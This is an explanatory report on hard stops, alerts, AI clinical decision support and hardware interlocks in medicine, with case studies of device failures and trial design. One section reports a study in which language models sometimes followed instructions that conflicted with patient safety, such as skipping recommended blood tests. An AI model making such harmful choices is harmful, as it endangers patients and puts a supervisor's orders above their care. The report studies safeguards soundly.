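Some clinicians found ways to avoid the hard stops. One hospital added a hard stop to a note template so that doctors would record the purpose of chemotherapy. Doctors reported avoiding the template, and the records did not improve. In another study, researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. False values would be a particular problem with an AI adviser, because they would remain in the record it reads. If a hard stop on morphine required a recent kidney test and a hurried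 doctor typed in a made-up normal result, the adviser would treat the patient's kidneys as healthy.

Clinicians can dismiss most computer alerts, and they usually do. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites override rates from 49% to 96%. A high rate does not prove carelessness. In the earlier example, only 15% of the monitor's trips were right, so a clinician could have overridden the other 85% without making a mistake. But clinicians who spend all day dismissing wrong alerts may dismiss a right one too.

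Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, of which 58 (84%) found that prescribing improved. The share was 89% among the 56 non-randomised studies but only 62% among the 13 randomised trials, so weak methods probably account for some of the apparent benefit. Most of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes. The randomised trials also had flaws, and only two clearly concealed which group the next participant would join.

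Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of these found a benefit. Three of the 11 were randomised. One found shorter stays in intensive care, another found a lower risk of injury, and the third was the trial by Strom. One of the non-randomised studies recorded more infections after surgery, although its researchers considered the rate acceptable. The proportion that found a benefit may be misleadingly high, because researchers may be more likely to report patient outcomes when they see an improvement.

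The results for alerts that resemble the morphine example are mixed. Alerts that link a drug order to a laboratory result, as a kidney check would, improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, and checks on dose size improved it in 6 of 7. But one study that Bell and colleagues cite found that alerts did not significantly reduce unsuitable doses for patients with kidney failure. Another found that alerts lowered opioid doses for eye conditions, while a randomised trial found no reduction in opioid prescribing. Another study found no effect on how often doctors prescribed opioids with benzodiazepines, sedatives that can also slow breathing.

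### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several points in the visit, from the first record of symptoms to the treatment plan.

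The model grades each part of the record green, yellow or red. Green means no concern. Yellow adds a notice that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Even a red alert is a soft stop, because the officer can acknowledge it and leave the decision unchanged.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its officers, in a way equivalent to random assignment within each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", grading every visit without showing the results. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error in visits from the last seven weeks. The error rates are approximate and were calculated from the reductions that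 Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful reductions for a cheap tool, but physicians still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where officers had it. The measure is also imprecise. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. They rated the notes without seeing the patient, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

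The colour grades were related to treatment quality. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment grade, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. But if Penda had made the final red grade a hard stop, about a third of the blocked plans would have been acceptable to the physicians, and a third of the plans graded green would still have gone through with an error.

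The alerts had little effect at first. In the first month, officers with the tool left a red grade unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who could not see the grades. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then fixed faults in the software, coached officers individually and showed each of them how their share of unresolved red grades compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed near 40%. The alerts and this campaign together therefore produced the later reduction in errors. A hospital that installed only the software might get the first month's results.

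Timing mattered too. Penda first ran the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. After the launch, many simultaneous requests slowed the tool so much that engineers had to rework it, which cut the average response time to below three seconds.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients to ask this question. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

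Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which concerned deaths. In one, a young adult with chest pain saw an officer who did not have AI Consult. The tool had issued several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer was not shown them. In the other, an infant with low blood oxygen saw an officer who did have the tool, and it issued red alerts recommending oxygen. This was early in the study, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the officers had seen and followed the alerts. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

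### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. From April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They followed patients for 14 days, and experts judged whether treatment had failed. The main analysis included 9,347 patients.

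Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

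The adjustment could change the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at the Pipeline clinic. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is therefore better, but a result that changes direction with adjustment is not strong evidence that the tool helps.

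The officers' records did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI Consult. But specific decisions, such as giving antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever or diagnosing high blood pressure, showed no clear difference. As with prescribing alerts, there was more improvement in what the software directly influenced than in what happened to patients.

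An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in 28% of cases.

Officers often disregarded advice that the panel thought was good, which supports using a harder stop. But a stop that required officers to comply before continuing would also have enforced 42 pieces of doubtful advice in every 1,000. Nobody knows whether the good advice would have prevented more injuries than the bad advice caused, because the panel rated the advice but not patients' outcomes. A compromise would be to require a second clinician's approval before an officer could proceed against a red alert, though many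 small clinics would have no second clinician available.

Several features of the trial might have hidden a real benefit. Penda added no incentives for officers to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Penda already audited its care closely, so it had less room to improve than many clinics. The trial used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice, although better advice alone would not make officers follow it.

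Unlike an interlock, AI Consult can also prompt an action that a clinician would have missed. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard signs of a heart defect in an infant and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri credited the tool and thought she would otherwise have sent the child home, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

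The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. In the AI group, 0.3% of patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Simulations based on its results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

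### Safety reminders for the AI system

While AI Consult checks a person's decisions, a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026 tested a safeguard on the AI system's own choices. Researchers led by Mount Sinai in New York gave 20 language models instructions that conflicted with patient safety, then tested whether a brief reminder to put safety first made the models less likely to follow those instructions.

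In one example from UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, the model received an instruction to skip recommended blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions presented the request as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The model chose among four actions, including obeying, keeping the tests or asking a clinician for help. With a safety reminder, the rate of potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

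The study tested models on prepared cases, not patients. According to Market Business News, 501 of the 601 cases were variants of 50 invented templates, and the other 100 came from a database of hospital records. The models produced more than 10 million answers because the researchers repeated the same cases with different instructions, reminders and models. The study shows that wording affects how models respond to unsafe instructions, but not how often a model in a hospital would receive such an instruction or whether a clinician would catch the result.

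Each model answered every version of a case ten times, and in about a fifth of these sets the answers were not all of the same type. Because answers can vary, testing an AI system before use can miss harmful choices. If a model has a 10% chance of making a harmful choice each time it is given a certain case, it will pass a single test of that case 90% of the time and ten tests in a row about 35% of the time.

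A reminder is also not an interlock, because the model can still make the harmful choice after receiving it. A fixed rule in the ordering system could instead prevent the model from cancelling a recommended blood test without a doctor's approval. That rule would apply whether or not the model followed the reminder, but it would cover only the tests someone had thought to list.

### How a trial could test a hardware interlock

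None of the studies described so far compared AI decision support with and without a hardware-enforced interlock. Such a trial would need advice that a machine acts on. The morphine adviser would be suitable, with doctors approving its recommendations and pumps delivering the drug.

The trial would need three groups, all using the same AI adviser and the pumps' usual safeguards. The first would have nothing more, the second would add a limit enforced by software, and the third would add the same limit enforced by hardware. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the limit helps, and comparing the last two would show whether hardware enforcement adds anything. The limit would have to be identical in the last two groups because a difference between them might otherwise come from a better rule rather than from the hardware.

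Researchers should randomise whole wards, because nurses who work with two types of pump might confuse them. In the first group, the software limit could run in shadow mode, as AI Consult did, to record what it would have blocked. This creates an ethical problem that Penda's study largely avoided. If the silent monitor recorded a pump starting at 20 milligrams an hour, staff would have to step in. That would protect the patient, but the trial would then count a near miss instead of an injury, making the groups look more alike.

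The main outcome should be injury, such as breathing so slow that the patient needs an antidote or a ventilator. The trial would also have to count the harms a limit can cause, including untreated pain, delayed doses and injections that staff give by hand to bypass the pump. Strom's trial shows why researchers should define these harms before a trial starts and agree on how many would justify stopping it.

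Reviewing the notes is not enough to judge whether each dose was right. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients, and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. Such an independent examination could catch an error that the notes don't reveal, such as a wrong weight used by both the adviser and its check.

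The greatest obstacle is the number of patients a study would need. The table gives approximate numbers for comparing two equal groups with the usual 80% chance of detecting each difference. The first row uses the rate given earlier for dangerously slow breathing with patient-controlled opioid pumps, and the other rates are illustrative.

| Injuries in the first group | Injuries in the second group | Patients needed in total |
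|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.15% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 94,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 940,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.1 million |

In each of the first three rows, the trial has to continue until about 70 patients have been injured, so it needs more patients when the injury is rarer. The last row is the most relevant to the argument for hardware, because a software limit would already stop most overdoses and hardware would help only in the rare cases where that limit failed too. Even a tenfold improvement would then be very hard to detect.

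Randomising wards or clinicians raises the numbers further, because patients of the same ward or clinician tend to have similar results. If m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their outcomes, the trial must be larger by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues had about 91 patients per officer. With that many patients per officer, a correlation of only 0.01 would make the factor 1.9 and raise the 94,000 patients in the second row to nearly 180,000.

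Dividing the question in two would be more practical. Engineers could test whether the hardware limit works by connecting the AI adviser to pumps that empty into a container instead of a patient. They could crash the software, misplace decimal points and enter wrong patient weights thousands of times. If the limit held in 3,000 randomly chosen faults, they could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 faults of those types. The test would not cover types of fault that nobody thought to include.

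A clinical trial could then focus on the side effects, which are common enough to measure. If delays in pain relief affected 1% of patients without the limit and 2% with it, a trial would need about 4,600 patients to detect the difference, before adjusting for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues followed about twice that many in three months.

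## How do interlocks fail?

Accident records show some of the faults that laboratory tests of an interlock should include. An interlock can fail because a part breaks, its sensor gives a wrong reading, people ignore or bypass it, or its limit no longer suits the treatment. None of the accidents described here involved AI, but an interlock on an AI-controlled device would depend on similar sensors, circuits and people.

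### A broken diode in Białystok

On 27 February 2001, a power cut shut down a linear accelerator at the Białystok Oncology Centre in Poland during a patient's treatment. Staff restarted the machine and treated that patient and four others, all of whom had had surgery for breast cancer. Each was supposed to receive 2 to 2.5 grays. Later that day, the hospital's physicists took measurements that implied a dose of about 100 grays per treatment. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts to investigate, and its report, *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004), estimates doses of roughly 60 to 80 grays from rib samples of three patients. All five needed surgery for radiation injuries.

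Two detectors in the beam's path measured the dose, but they shared one power supply and one fuse. When the fuse failed, both gave readings that were far too low. A control circuit compared these readings with the intended dose rate and raised the current in the electron gun to make up the apparent shortfall. Like the Therac-25, the machine could also produce X-rays, so it had plenty of beam power in reserve. The physicists measured a dose rate 37 times normal.

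The machine had several other protections, but none of them stopped the beam.

| Protection | Why it did not stop the beam |
|---|---|
| Second dose detector | It shared a fuse with the first |
| Interlock against a failure of dose monitoring | A broken diode kept the fault signal from reaching it |
| Limit on the electron gun's current | The setting allowed 1.46 amperes instead of the usual 1.2 |
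| Counter that ends treatment at the prescribed dose | It counted the same false signal, so it ran slowly |
| Backup timer | The physicist extended it from 1.3 to 1.5 minutes so that the slow counter could finish |

The display showed about a third of the usual dose rate, which suggested that patients were getting too little radiation. Staff stopped treatments only after patients reported itching and burning.

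The setting of the current limit greatly affected the dose. When the IAEA's experts recreated the faults, a 1.5-minute treatment delivered 100 to 110 grays with the limit near its setting on the day of the accident. With the limit just above the normal working current, the dose was about 10 grays, still at least four times the prescription. Holmberg (2007), in *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, writes that staff raised this limit after the restart to complete the treatments. In its account of the day, the IAEA mentions only the change to the timer.

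The interlock could tolerate one fault. In a test with the fuse removed and the diode intact, the accelerator would not start. But the diode may have broken long before the fuse did. The manufacturer suggested that someone had damaged it while soldering. Nobody would have noticed, because the machine's startup test of the dose monitoring showed a green light if no fault signal arrived, and with the diode broken, none could arrive.

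A fail-safe version would work like the opioid pump's expiring permission. The beam would stay on only while a signal confirmed that the monitoring was working, so a broken diode would turn the beam off.

The known way to catch hidden faults is a self-test that simulates a failure and confirms that the interlock responds. International standards, which this accelerator predated, now require such a test of the protection against excessive dose rates before or between treatments. The machine treated about 40 patients a day, so testing the diode once a year would have left a fault unnoticed for six months on average, or about 5,000 treatments. A test before every treatment would have caught it before the next patient.

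Self-tests take time, though. The IAEA recommends measuring the beam's output after every power failure, and the hospital sometimes had two power cuts a day. The machine's manual required these measurements after shutdowns caused by a malfunction, but did not list power cuts.

A self-test can also cause a false trip. The Tandem Mobi insulin pump alerts the user with a vibrating motor, and its software tests the motor by checking the current through it. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* of 2025, some software versions wrongly detected a motor failure, which stopped the insulin and disabled the pump. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025. The test was meant to ensure users noticed alarms, but stopping the insulin was more dangerous than a failed motor would usually have been.

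### When the sensor is wrong

The control circuit in Białystok worked as designed, but its input was false. Any closed-loop device can fail this way, including one in which an AI system sets the dose.

In November 2025, after internal testing, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus glucose sensors could read too low. People who trusted these readings might eat too much or skip insulin. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue", according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. A July 2024 recall covered sensors that could read too high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths for that problem.

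These figures don't measure how often the sensors caused harm. A person with diabetes can become seriously ill while wearing a sensor that works, and the FDA does not state that the false readings caused each injury. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected, but dividing the injuries by that number would not give the risk, because many of those sensors may have worked properly and some injuries probably went unreported. HealthDay's earlier count was just over 700 injuries worldwide, about 60 of them in the United States. The count might have risen later partly because publicity prompted people to report injuries that had already happened.

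On an automated insulin pump, a sensor reading that is too low can stop insulin unnecessarily. A reading that is too high is worse because it can cause an overdose and disable the protection against it. Tandem's Control-IQ+ software uses the same sensor readings to increase, decrease and suspend insulin, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Voluntary Medical Device Correction*. If a sensor read 40 mg/dL too high, a pump that stops insulin at 70 mg/dL would not stop until the patient's true glucose had fallen to 30 mg/dL. Until then, the software might keep adding insulin.

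An interlock that relies on the same sensor as the AI is not independent of the AI. Building the interlock in hardware would not change this, because if the sensor is wrong, even a perfect circuit would compare the wrong reading with its limit.

The usual countermeasure is a second sensor of a different kind, because two sensors from the same faulty batch might make the same error. The FDA advises people to check their blood glucose with a finger-stick meter when a sensor's reading doesn't match their symptoms. The test costs little, but the person has to suspect a problem first, which is unlikely during sleep.

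An automatic comparison needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. The table assumes that each sensor falsely signals danger 1% of the time and misses 1% of real dangers, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule for tripping | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor signals danger | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors signals danger | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors signal danger | 0.01% | 2% |
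| At least two of three sensors signal danger | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two sensors can greatly reduce one type of error only by doubling the other. A two-sensor rule that misses fewer dangers but causes more unnecessary stops would suit a morphine pump, because a brief unnecessary stop does little harm. An insulin pump would benefit more from three sensors, but few people would want to wear and replace that many.

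A separate sensor can also injure patients through false trips. Insulin pumps have a detector for blocked tubing because a blockage can leave a patient without insulin. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report of a recall, describes Tandem Mobi pumps that detected blockages when there were none. Each false alarm suspended insulin until the user acknowledged it and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. As with the glucose sensors, this total doesn't give a rate or prove that the alarms caused every injury.

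### Alarms that staff stop believing

False trips can also weaken an interlock because people learn to ignore it. *Experience with an online helpdesk for equipment fault reporting* (McNamara, Williams and Carolan, 2013) describes how an Australian cancer centre tried to prevent this. One of its accelerators repeatedly tripped an interlock that signals a dose discrepancy or a failure of dose monitoring. The centre treated this as a fault of the highest urgency, so a physicist had to attend each time.

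The trips coincided with periods when the machine's timing system had a newer version of a circuit board. The older version tripped a different interlock, in the control computer. The centre worried that staff might become complacent about repeated dose warnings, so in February 2012 it put the older board back. Dose interlocks became less frequent and the computer interlocks returned. The swap was probably sensible because it kept the more important warning credible, but neither board prevented both kinds of trip. McNamara and colleagues do not report that staff had begun to ignore the dose interlock.

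Staff ignored a warning at a cancer centre in Indiana, Pennsylvania, in November 1992. A machine there treated tumours by moving a small piece of radioactive iridium through thin tubes (catheters) into the patient's body. The wire holding the iridium broke, leaving it inside the patient. A radiation monitor on the wall sounded an alarm, but staff assumed it was false and sent the patient back to a nursing home. She died five days later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in *Release of Patients Treated with Temporary Implants* (1992) that the monitor often gave false alarms. Its preliminary finding was that staff seemed to have been "conditioned, by repetitive false alarms" to ignore the monitor.

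The NRC's *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (1993) reports that the official autopsy attributed the death to radiation exposure and that more than 90 other people were exposed. The loss was discovered only when the iridium triggered radiation alarms at a waste incinerator in Ohio and people there responded.

The wall monitor was an alarm, not an interlock, so it could not stop anyone from leaving. An interlock might have helped, but staff who think a safeguard is broken also have a reason to disable it. The NRC already required a check with a hand-held radiation detector before the patient left, which would have largely avoided the consequences, but staff relied on the wall monitor instead. Medtech Insight reports that the manufacturer, Omnitron, later planned two automatic checks. One would compare the length of wire sent out with the length that came back, and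 the other would detect whether the iridium had returned to its shielded container. These would measure different things, so one fault would be unlikely to defeat both. Omnitron had not decided whether to charge hospitals for changing existing machines.

Keeping a log of trips and overrides can help staff find the cause of repeated false alarms before people stop responding to them. The Australian centre replaced its paper logbooks with an online system, and staff made more than 1,300 entries in three years. The records showed that one accelerator still tripped for an excessive dose rate one to four times a month after engineers adjusted it, so the adjustment had not fixed the underlying fault. Maintaining the database took only one or two hours a month, not counting the time spent investigating faults. Some entries were misleading because staff recorded the first interlock on the screen,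 rather than the one that mattered, when several tripped together.

A log for an AI system should include the rejected recommendation, the sensor readings, and the name of anyone who overrode the interlock, with their reason. If most trips turn out to be false, the hospital can correct the monitor instead of telling staff to pay more attention.

### Removing a safeguard with a wrench

Hospitals store some of their oxygen as a liquid in large insulated vessels. The connectors on these vessels fit only oxygen supply systems, so a vessel of nitrogen should be impossible to attach. This interlock is mechanical and has no software or sensor to fail. Yet the FDA's *Guidance for Hospitals, Nursing Homes, and Other Health Care Facilities* (2001) reports seven deaths and 15 injuries in four years from connecting the wrong gas.

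In December 2000, a nursing home in Bellbrook, Ohio, was running low on oxygen and sent a maintenance worker to connect a new vessel. He chose one that held nitrogen, and it would not fit, so he replaced its fitting with one from an empty oxygen vessel and connected it. Four residents died. In Idaho in 1998, a delivery worker used a wrench to make the same kind of swap, and two hospital patients died. A patient in Nebraska died in 1997 after a hospital employee connected argon in this way, again when oxygen was running low.

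In all these cases the interlock worked at first, because the wrong vessel did not fit. The FDA found that the workers had not been properly trained and did not understand that the mismatch was a safeguard. They also had not checked the label. They probably took the mismatch for an ordinary plumbing problem, and at least two of them had a reason to solve it quickly because of the oxygen shortage. These accidents show that a mechanical safeguard can fail when people can't tell why it has stopped them, though not how often staff bypass physical interlocks in general.

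The FDA advised facilities to train staff, store medical and industrial gases separately, and call the supplier if a fitting did not match. It also recommended that a knowledgeable person check each new connection before any gas reached a patient. These measures take staff time but require no new equipment.

A stronger countermeasure is a fitting that users can't remove. An industry association recommended permanent connections in 2001, but many vessels did not have them. *Medical Gas Containers and Closures; Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (FDA, 2006) proposed making secure fittings compulsory, and the final rule (FDA, 2016) requires gas-specific connections that only the manufacturer can readily remove or replace. Suppliers have to modify their vessels and lose some freedom to use one vessel for different gases.

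Some interlocks need an authorised override, because an emergency may justify a treatment they would normally block. A morphine pump might let a doctor exceed its cap for ten minutes after entering a reason and a personal code, both of which the pump would record. This would be safer than an unrecorded injection by hand. A physical key or switch would keep the AI system from using the override, although someone could leave the key in the pump.

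### Limits that go out of date

A limit that was correct when engineers set it can become dangerous when the treatment changes. For example, if a hospital switched to morphine bags with five times the concentration, a flow cap that used to allow 5 milligrams an hour would allow 25, and would no longer stop the decimal error.

The clearest documented case involved stored data, not a hardware limit. Holmberg describes a US hospital that replaced the radioactive cobalt in a radiotherapy machine. A physicist updated the data for calculating treatment times, except for treatments that used an accessory called trimmer bars, because the oncologist had said the hospital would no longer use them. When the hospital later started using them again, the old file still contained the previous source's strength, so the calculated times were too long and patients received overdoses.

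Holmberg gives no doses for this case, but the dose delivered in a given time is proportional to the source's strength. Cobalt-60 loses half its strength about every five years. If the new source were twice as strong as the value in the file, the calculated time would deliver twice the intended dose. A hardware timer whose maximum was set for the old source would not have prevented this, because it would have allowed the same excessive times.

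Staff may also change their methods to get around an outdated limit. At a radiotherapy clinic in Panama, the treatment planning software had limits that did not suit the staff's needs, so they found another way to enter the data. The software accepted the entries without a warning but calculated the wrong treatment times. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that patients received twice the normal dose between August 2000 and February 2001. Blocking the new method would have prevented these overdoses, but staff would still have needed a safe way to plan the treatments.

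In anaesthesia, new practice may have weakened a physical limit. To reduce waste, anaesthetists can supply fresh gas slowly and let the patient rebreathe most of the exhaled gas. *Feasibility and Safety Properties of Metabolic-Flow Anesthesia Driven by Automated Gas Control®* explains that the patient keeps absorbing oxygen, so the share of oxygen in the lungs can fall below the level set on the machine. A mechanical guard that controlled only the mixture entering the machine would not detect this fall. Newer machines address this with software that adjusts the oxygen automatically.

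Hardware limits are usually slower to correct than software. Tandem fixed the false motor failures with a downloadable update, but its later recall for false blockage alarms required removing some pumps. The secure gas fittings became compulsory 15 years after the FDA's first advisory, although much of that delay came from rule-making rather than changing the fittings. Fast updates can also introduce new errors, as the pacemaker correction did.

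Scheduled reviews can catch outdated limits. The IAEA recommends reassessing existing equipment whenever a new safety standard appears. Hospitals should also review a limit when they change a drug's concentration, start treating a new group of patients or update the AI system, because waiting for a yearly review could leave a dangerous limit in place for months. Each review takes pharmacists' and engineers' time, and changing a hardware limit can put the device out of use while they test it. To prevent casual changes between reviews, the IAEA suggests sealing safety-critical controls and allowing only trained engineers to access them. A seal on the electrical current limit in Białystok might have kept the setting low, but it would also have slowed legitimate adjustments.

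### What hardware prevents, leaves unchanged and adds

Failures in the AI system's software cannot defeat a hardware-enforced limit, and neither an intruder on the hospital's network nor staff at a keyboard can bypass it.

A hardware interlock does not correct a false sensor reading or an outdated limit, restore trust after many false trips, or stop a person with tools or a syringe from bypassing it.

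A hardware interlock also adds parts that can break, often without a sign until someone needs them. Another FDA *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns Tandem t:slim X2 pumps in which faulty speaker wiring can stop insulin delivery. Maintenance can introduce faults too. At the Australian cancer centre, an accelerator began tripping for a low dose rate after engineers replaced a bulging capacitor without fully testing the circuit.

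The value of the added parts depends on how often they fail and what happens when they do. Suppose a hardware limit prevents one overdose in a million infusions, but faults in its parts needlessly stop one infusion in 10,000. It would cause 100 needless stops for each overdose it prevented, so it would reduce harm only if a stop did less than 1% as much harm as an overdose. A brief pause in morphine with a nurse nearby would probably do less harm than that, but an unnoticed overnight stop in insulin might do more.
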